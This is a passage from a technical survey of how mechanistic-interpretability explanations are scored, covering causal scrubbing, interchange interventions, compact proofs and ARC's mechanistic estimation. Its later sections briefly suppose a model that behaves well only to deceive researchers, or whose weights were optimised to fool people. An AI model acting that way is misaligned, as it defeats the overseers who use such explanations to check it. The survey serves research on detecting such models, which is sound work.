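| Two heads compare the counts, and one checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the string opens correctly | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adds how the order head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
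| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Baseline with shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score rose from 88% to 93% because the revised hypothesis was more accurate. The first hypothesis had missed that the counting heads also react when a string starts with a closing parenthesis. Its score of 88% gave no clear sign of this mistake, because the wrong rule agreed with the right one on most strings and causal scrubbing penalises a wrong rule only where the two disagree.

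The next three hypotheses add detail, and each scores lower than 93%. In one, the counting heads rely on a first-layer head that measures the proportion of opening parentheses. Another breaks the order head's input down by position in the string. This hypothesis first scored 77%, then rose to 84% when the team accounted for the first-layer head also attending a little to earlier positions. The change again made the hypothesis more accurate but left it roughly as specific.

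Part of the drop comes from the number of swaps, not the size of the mistakes. The order head checks for a violation anywhere in the string, and under the detailed hypothesis the test draws a separate input for each position. Suppose each swapped activation has a 1% chance of falsely indicating a violation. With 40 positions, the chance of at least one false indication is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A nearly correct claim about every position can therefore score badly when the test applies it to all of them at once.

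More detail can also raise the score for a bad reason. When the team made the 77% hypothesis more specific, by drawing the components of each position's input from different strings, the score rose to 84%. Mixing components from several strings had diluted misleading signs of a violation in the activations. The researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified. They suggested letting an adversary require the components to come from the same string whenever the hypothesis allows it, which would have brought the score back to 77%.

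### Worse than a constant guess

Only 26% of the strings were balanced. A program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the most detailed hypothesis's loss of 1.22. The researchers pointed this out after publishing the results and acknowledged that they should have included the comparison. If this constant guess were the baseline, the hypothesis would score −113% instead of 72%.

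The researchers argued in defence that the scrubbed model still carries information about the right answer but is far too confident. The intact model is almost always right and gives extreme probabilities, and the swaps preserve this confidence even when they make the answer wrong. The researchers expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's confidence would make it much better than the constant guess, but didn't report testing this.

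The table allows a rough check. The scrubbed model is right on 82% of the strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. If the scrubbed model kept the same answers but gave each one 82% confidence, its loss would be −0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18, or about 0.47. That is lower than the constant guess's 0.573, so the defence holds, but this simple correction closes only about 18% of the gap between the constant guess and the intact model. A better correction could close more by using differences in confidence between strings. A colleague still objected that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification.

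Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, wrote a few months after publication that he had been wrong to think he understood the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation scoring 95% was basically correct. The team was getting lower scores, and he thought those explanations might be good enough for safety work or might be too incomplete to be useful.

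He proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging the explanations by what people can do with them. For example, an explanation might help people construct inputs that fool the model, or tell which of two mechanisms the model is using. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by whether they write well.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available. He said the project's main contribution was negative results, which had led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability within months. He also doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples. A commenter replied that the method had seen some use on very small models, and that an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Barez and colleagues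 still list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to test causal claims about circuits.

### How false hypotheses pass

A hypothesis can be wrong and still recover all the loss if the swaps help on some inputs and hurt equally on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this cancellation. In one of its examples, a program has to add up a list whose last number is always 1 or −1. The program adds the numbers correctly but adds 2 to the result, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number.

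Under this hypothesis, the last number can come from any other list. Half the time the new number matches the old one, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1, which lowers the total by 2 and happens to cancel the program's mistake. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for randomly shuffled answers, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

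Comparing errors on individual inputs reveals the problem, because the errors change in half the cases. Another remedy is to choose the most damaging permitted swap instead of a random one. Always using 1 as the last number gives errors of 2 and 4 equally often, so the average error rises to 3 and the score falls to 75%.

According to the post, cancellation occurs mainly when a model performs imperfectly, because a model with no errors can't improve. Language models always have some loss, so cancellation can occur when they are scored by an average. Comparing outputs directly would prevent swaps from improving the score, but, like KL divergence, it would also require an explanation to reproduce the model's noise.

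One of the method's creators responded that a causal-scrubbing score is best understood as a test of an especially demanding prediction, that making all the permitted swaps at once should leave the average loss unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis, because false hypotheses can make true predictions. But the researcher rejected the complaint that the test is too strict, because a fully correct hypothesis of this kind should pass it.

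### Combining several partial hypotheses

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas *interchange interventions* make swaps that should change it in a predictable way. Interchange interventions belong to the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects.

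Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one layer holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4, but replaces the part of that layer's activation that should hold 2 + 3 with its value from a run on 5 + 1 + 7. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now compute 6 + 4 and answer 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

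As with loss recovered, a middling score is hard to interpret. If 70% of the swaps succeed, the algorithm may be nearly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explored the second possibility in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, no hypothesis about a single intermediate step described the network accurately, except the trivial one that it contained enough information to give the answer.

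Pîslar and colleagues therefore assigned different inputs to different algorithms. For some inputs, a layer might already hold the sum of the first two numbers, while for others it still holds the numbers separately. They assigned inputs that fit none of the proposed algorithms to the trivial hypothesis. The *strength* of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to one of the proposed algorithms, and its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy.

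To build the combination, they recorded which swaps between pairs of inputs succeeded under each algorithm. For each algorithm, they ranked the inputs by how often their swaps succeeded, then grouped inputs from the top of the list while the group's accuracy stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its algorithm and repeated the procedure on the remaining inputs.

They also trained GPT-2 Small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not true and false)". When they required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs. One combination of algorithms covered 75%, and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, every hypothesis, combined or not, covered all the inputs.

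This lets an analyst choose between explaining more inputs and explaining them more reliably. For a single algorithm, the coarse and strict versions are also nested, because both groups start from the top of the same list. But strength measures only how many inputs the algorithms cover, not how detailed they are. The assignment also relies on the results of the swaps so, like Nguyen's closest n-gram rule, it gives no predictions for new inputs.

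### Perfect fits to untrained networks

Before making an interchange intervention, a researcher has to find where the network stores the relevant quantity. The quantity may be spread across many neurons, so the usual method is to learn a rotation of the activation that gathers it into a few coordinates. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

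The definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map, not only linear ones such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer. Roughly, swapping coordinates creates combinations that no single input would produce, and an unrestricted map can translate each of these into whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer.

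Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. They used the naming task from the previous circuits, with an algorithm that chooses the answer by checking whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In the Pythia models, a flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy even on networks with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely.

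Making the map more flexible is another kind of effort that can raise fidelity without improving the explanation. If an untrained network scores as well as a trained one, the score is no evidence about what training produced.

The maps did not always fit perfectly or generalise. In a task that compares pairs of vectors, a hypothesis that the network copies its first input scored only about 50% with every map tested, apparently because even the non-linear map was too small. In the naming task, the map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so testing on new names would have shown that the fit was largely memorised. But maps sometimes did generalise to unseen examples of the same kind, and Sutter and colleagues don't know why.

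Allowing only linear maps avoids the general result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such cases in small networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence of more complex representations in language models and shows that linear maps can produce false matches. In its experiments, rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. Adding a more general linear step made the maps more flexible, but also more likely to link unrelated features in a way that imitated the hypothesised variable. In one case, the resulting map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

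## Proofs and estimates computed from the weights

Nearly all the scores in the previous sections come from running a model on a sample of inputs, so they can miss mistakes that appear only on other inputs. An argument from the weights can cover every input. Counting the arithmetic operations the argument requires also measures effort in a way that doesn't depend on how fast an analyst works.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

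In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and on average they got 99.92% of all possible inputs right. They all used the same mechanism, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the answer. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so if the input contains 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47.

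The researchers turned this explanation into programs that prove a minimum accuracy. Each program computes a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, a program can run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and return the exact accuracy; at the other, it can return zero without computing anything. The programs in between use the explanation to handle many inputs together, with worst-case bounds for anything the explanation leaves out.

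Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. One shows that the model must answer an input correctly if it answers certain simpler inputs correctly. The simpler inputs keep the largest number and the last number, and fill the other places using at most one other value from the original input. The program then only has to check combinations of three values instead of four. Shorter proofs check two at a time by grouping all the numbers well below the largest.

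| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Checks three values at a time | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Checks two values at a time | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Checks two values and simplifies the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

Doing sixteen times as much arithmetic raises the guarantee from 70% to 95%, but closing most of the remaining gap takes another four million times as much. The guarantee also depends on how well a proof uses the explanation. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), and checking every combination of x, y and z would take too long. Adding the separate minimums of f and g gives a valid lower bound, but the two minimums may come from different values of y. If f is 0 for some values of y and 10 for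 others, and g is within 1 of 0 or −10 respectively, the true minimum is −1 but the separate minimums add up to −11. The averaging trick moves the average of g for each y into the first term before taking the minimums, which gives −1. The trick doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. An analyst who knows which quantities barely vary can tell where it will help.

The last column of the table measures how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the numbers still needed to specify the model's behaviour if all the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were true. A proof that runs every input makes no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. A proof that splits the model into separate paths leaves only the entries of a few matrices. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of these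 unexplained dimensions. Like specificity in causal scrubbing, the count reflects how much an explanation claims. The guaranteed accuracy tests whether those claims hold closely enough.

Some proofs about the 151 models treat the attention scores as a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varied between models. At a fixed proof length, guarantees were generally stronger for models with a higher ratio, where the single-pattern explanation is more accurate. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

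### How small errors ruin a proof

The matrix of attention scores is a product of four smaller matrices. Replacing the whole product with its strongest pattern leaves little error, but computing the product takes time. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately is faster, but the proof must then allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

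Whether errors are aligned or unrelated also affects how well explanations of separate layers combine. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for 100. Over three such steps in succession, the typical error grows to 1,000 and the worst case to a million. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't line up. In that case, a proof has to either track the errors in detail or give a useless bound. They suggest settling for guarantees that hold in typical cases instead of the worst case.

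### From proofs to estimates

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, want to calculate a model's average output from its weights by treating quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. This produces a mechanistic estimate, which can be accurate even if nobody can prove how accurate it is.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a small logic circuit that computes (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), where each input is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. An explanation that includes the shared input corrects the estimate, and this doesn't require running the circuit.

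A mechanistic estimator may run a model on some inputs, but it can't simply extrapolate from them to the rest. Suppose a rough calculation gives an average output of 0, and the model is then run on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and returns 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred known cases and return 100/2ⁿ, unless an explanation showed why the model should return 1 on the other inputs too. ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

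A model's structure may make some questions much easier to answer by calculation than by sampling. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one. An estimator that can rely on the independence needs only about three million runs to estimate the separate probabilities, which it can then multiply.

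### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ, and let π be an explanation of it in a form that a computer can use. The first version of the *matching sampling principle* states that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

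1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − average output)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output).
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what random sampling achieves. Averaging N runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so 1/ε² runs give an error of ε² times the variance. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 allows 100 runs and a squared error of 1% of the variance, while ε = 0.01 allows 10,000 runs and a squared error of 0.01% of the variance.

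This is a formal version of graceful improvement. Quadrupling the computing time halves the error bound, which can be made arbitrarily small. The same explanation has to work for every tolerance, because π comes before ε in the statement. As with an anytime algorithm, an analyst can therefore stop at a rough estimate or continue to a more precise one, using the same explanation of the network.

But the principle concerns fidelity to a network's average output, which is a narrower standard than most of the methods so far use. An estimate can be right even if it's little help in predicting the output on any single input. The explanation may also be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. ARC wants algorithms to use these explanations and doesn't expect people to understand them.

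### Why only match sampling?

ARC expects mechanistic estimates of trained networks to beat sampling by a wide margin, but it doesn't think they can do so in every case. Suppose a network receives 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits and 0 for the rest. The explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but it doesn't need to include a reason why the figure is 49% instead of 50%, because that is chance. The estimator can find the figure by checking all 1,024 settings.

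With time for only 512 checks, the estimator can count those settings exactly and assume that half of the others return 1. For a random table of this kind, its expected squared error is a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which is a modest improvement. With time for all 1,024 checks, the estimate is exact, whereas sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. How much the explanation helps therefore depends on how much of the network's behaviour is unstructured and how much of that the estimator has time to check.

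### Why the principle needs a context

The first version of the principle has a loophole, since π could contain the network's average output. G could then copy it and pass at every tolerance without using any information about how the network works.

ARC closed the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. For a random context, G has to estimate the average output over all values of x. The explanation has to be the same for every context, so it can't contain the answer to whichever question comes up. With a 100-bit context there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many to answer in advance. The second condition becomes

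average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × (average over c of the variance of M(c, x) over x)

The condition only has to hold on average over contexts. If it had to hold for every context, c could be the code of an arbitrarily complicated program for the network to run, and G would have to estimate that program's output without any explanation of it.

### Training and explaining together

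An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a stronger *train and explain* version of the principle. Suppose a training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights, and the seed determines both the initial weights and the random choices of training data. Under this version, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation in at most a fixed multiple of the time T takes. The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts.

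E can follow every step of training and add to the explanation as structure forms in the weights. In a later update, one of ARC's researchers argued that this may be necessary. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of how the weights arose could still explain them.

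The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. Suppose a training algorithm tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can record this as it happens, but there may be no short proof of it from the weights alone. ARC accepts such unverified claims because E is part of the method, and the guarantee covers the average result of using T, E and G together.

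### Estimating the output of random networks

The best evidence for the principle comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called *cumulant propagation* to estimate the average outputs of MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method tracks the approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

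Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants by the exact rule. The means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
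3. At each activation function, calculate the new cumulants approximately.
4. After the last layer, return the means.

The networks mostly used the ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero. If a neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Suppose two such neurons have jointly normal inputs with a covariance of 0.1. With K = 2, the algorithm estimates the covariance of their outputs as 0.025, multiplying 0.1 by ½ for each neuron because each is active half the time. The exact value is about 0.0008 higher. In a wide random network, most covariances are small, so the terms the algorithm leaves out are smaller still.

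Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a large width n, the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᴷ. The best version of their method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Their method is faster than sampling by a factor of about n if the network is wide enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but tests with ReLU showed the same pattern.

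In networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. They did even better on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a four-layer network's last hidden neurons would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, but the algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

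These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, partly because the researchers did little to optimise the code.

### More cumulants can make the estimate worse

Cumulant propagation does not improve gracefully for every network. With eight hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms start to do worse than sampling when K reaches 4. In narrow or very deep networks, raising K can even increase the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most (L/n)ᴷ times a constant that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. Doubling the depth would then double this bound for K = 1 and multiply it by 16 for K = 4. Depth doesn't affect the accuracy of sampling for a given number of runs.

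The improvement with width also depends on two corrections. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so an approximation that works for covariances between different neurons fails for variances. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, and it also tracks one extra number when K is odd. When Wu and colleagues removed both corrections, the error no longer fell with width, and the method couldn't compete with sampling.

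In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to find better methods. ARC said that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" but that it was confident people could improve them. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the average activation of every neuron within a fixed computing budget. The ranking depends on the estimates for the last layer. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

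The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers and a width of 256, and the next round, Phase 1, used 32 layers. Cumulants did poorly at that depth. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the entries, lists methods that propagate moments or cumulants as "closed as a competitor". *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that first propagated covariances, then scored 23 times better by sampling with inputs chosen so that their errors partly cancel. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs instead of random ones. This entry scored 4.2 times better than the reference for ordinary sampling, on a measure that rewards both low error and using little compute.

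AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced networks with 16 layers and a width of 1,024. If the conjecture about (L/n)ᴷ is right, cumulant propagation should work much better on these networks, because the ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where it had beaten sampling by 10 to 100 times. One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged a covariance-based estimate and a sampling estimate, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and scored about 25% better than its baseline.

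None of this refutes the matching sampling principle, which is only that some mechanistic method can match sampling. But nobody has shown that one does for deep random networks. Wu and colleagues list this case as an open problem, along with narrow networks at very high precision.

### Three trained networks

Training makes estimation harder. Random weights keep activations close to a normal distribution, so the lowest-order departures from it matter most. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures much more important. An explanation would have to identify these for the estimator, and an algorithm would have to update the explanation at every training step. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and the method for updating explanations to the inductive step, which it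 expects to be much harder.

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard even tiny trained networks can be to explain. It contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The models ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three models in ARC's case study has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to point to the smaller one. It makes a mistake on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. A version that ARC constructed by hand never makes a mistake, and it shows how the mechanism works:

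1. After reading x₀, the two hidden neurons hold max(x₀, 0) and max(−x₀, 0).
2. After reading x₁, they hold max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and max(x₀ − x₁, 0).
3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is x₀ − x₁.

If the numbers are 5 and 3, the scores are −2 and 2, so the model picks the second position, which holds the 3.

The trained model does almost the same thing with slightly uneven weights. Its score for the second position minus its score for the first is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the model is right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, so the model is accurate there only if the coefficients are nearly equal.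 They agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The model is therefore wrong only in two thin wedges next to this line, which together cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas measuring such a low rate by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs.

### Forty bits of surprise

*Surprise accounting* is ARC's stricter test of whether an explanation is complete. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself to any surprise that remains once the explanation is known. A check that had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of coming out as it did contributes k bits. The count for the ten-parameter model is as follows.

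| Step | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons without changing what the model computes | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten parameters | 10 |
| Check whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Deduce the regions and the form of the score difference | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
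| Remaining surprise about the model's accuracy | About 0 |
| **Total** | **About 40** |

The rescaling and the deduction add nothing to the total because they would work for any model with the same properties. More than half the total comes from the coefficients being nearly equal in two regions. An explanation could omit this check and save 22 bits, but the model's near-perfect accuracy would then be surprising.

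ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach this accuracy, so ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly low enough. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody has measured how many bits training used.

Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The surprise in the checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, and the calculation would take longer than sampling.

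The second model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and its researchers think they more or less fully understand the model, though they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one.

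The third model has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons compute. One approximates the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Another computes how much the most recent number raised that maximum, and a third computes how far the most recent number falls below the maximum so far. The other two compute similar differences, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because it changes the overall maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. Using this idea, the researchers built a model by hand that is right 99% of the time.

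They still couldn't explain the trained model's accuracy. Most of the other eleven neurons have many strong connections, and most of the neurons have no clear counterpart in the handmade model. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the analysis doesn't track the effect of their errors. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling for this model as a major breakthrough.

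Understanding five of the sixteen neurons would count as progress under most of the measures in earlier sections, but it hasn't produced a competitive estimate of the model's accuracy. This may be because ARC's standard requires an account of how everything interacts. The analysis, which was mostly traditional interpretability, may also be the wrong method. ARC thinks the solution will have to combine features like these with symmetry-based checks, and that algorithms will have to do most of the analysis.

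### Could explanations be as cheap as training?

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gives a reason for optimism in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. If researchers can define an explanation formally and check its quality, finding one becomes a search problem with a clear objective, and they can run that search while they train the model.

Suppose an explanation never needs more parameters than the model. If training found models by trying random weights, random search would find an explanation at least as quickly, because there would be no more possibilities to try. If training instead made small random changes and kept those that helped, each change to the model would need an equal or smaller change to the explanation. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for these changes, it can probably be extended to gradient descent, which is how researchers actually train networks.

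Some explanations are larger than the system they explain. In the Game of Life, simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. The rules take about 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the results may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano answers that a pattern only affects the results if it appears often enough. Gliders, for example, are small patterns that travel across the grid and can arise from random starting cells. A search that uses as much computing as the simulation should find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them. He therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computing than finding the model and running it.

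This argument shows at most that the conjecture is plausible. Christiano acknowledges that he has neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a compelling counterexample. The hardness of finding minimal circuits doesn't settle the question, because an explainer can use information from training and doesn't need to find the smallest explanation. He also thinks that if no efficient method can find explanations that distinguish a camera showing a safe person from a camera that someone has tampered with, there may be no efficient way to train a detector for the difference.

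### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that this can work for models trained on real data. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the two names appear together in its training text. That association comes from political history, so an explanation of the network has to take it as given. But if researchers can take anything as given, they could treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data. The explanation would then miss a model that behaves well only to deceive them.

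His second objection is that the search for explanations could take far longer than training. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and run out before reaching the mechanisms that matter for safety. Matolcsi knew of no good way to direct the search to the right questions. He put the chance that ARC's full plan would succeed at about zero, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%.

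ARC's researchers have changed their view since he wrote this. In 2026, one of them replied that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation, so only facts about outside data can be taken as given. Wu and colleagues describe the conjecture behind this view as bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

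According to the same reply, the search no longer requires deciding which behaviours deserve an explanation. A single explanation, about as long as the network, should describe all the structure that training produced in it. The estimator then uses computing time to handle the unstructured details, as with the 1,024 settings in the earlier example. This goal is clearer than the previous one but more ambitious, because the explanation has to cover everything the model has learned.

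For outside data, the researcher proposed preferring simple facts. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that favours simple assumptions would therefore accept the first and try to explain the second. The update from ARC adds that training may have optimised a model's weights to fool people, but nothing has optimised the natural world in the same way, so it seems safer to learn about the data by sampling than to learn about the model that way. Neither response settles which facts about the data an explanation should include, and ARC has worked on this much less than on random networks.

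The main gap is still the step from random to trained networks. The update acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. Matolcsi said he would change his mind if one method could explain several different networks performing different algorithmic tasks. He would be extremely impressed, and would then have some hope that the method might work for more realistic models.

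## Spending machine effort on the search for explanations

Christiano's argument that explaining a model could take no more computation than training it requires a score for explanations that a computer can optimise. In several existing methods, researchers fix the form of an explanation, such as a sentence about a feature or a set of edges in a circuit, and a computer searches for one that scores well. Because the search selects for whatever raises the score, extra computation could produce more convincing explanations without making them truer.

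### Describing a feature in words

Paulo and Belrose rewrote part of a model in words. One language model described each feature from passages that activated it, and another used the descriptions to predict activations on new text. Researchers can also score a description of a neuron or feature by using it to predict activations and comparing them with the real ones, usually by Pearson correlation. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4. Predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 2 score a perfect 1, because they rise and fall in proportion to the real values. Predictions of 0, 8, 8 and 4 score only 0.45, because they wrongly include an activation on the second token.

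The choice of new passages therefore matters. If all of them activate the feature, the test barely penalises a description that is too broad, because it includes no passages where the description would produce false positives, the errors that ruined Paulo and Belrose's rewrite.

Bills and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring in 2023 and described every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Mills, Su and colleagues point out in *ALMANACS* (2023) that this is far too many neurons for people to check by hand. Bills and colleagues' scores rose when the explaining model revised its first description using further examples, and when a stronger model wrote the descriptions.

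### Training a model to read activations

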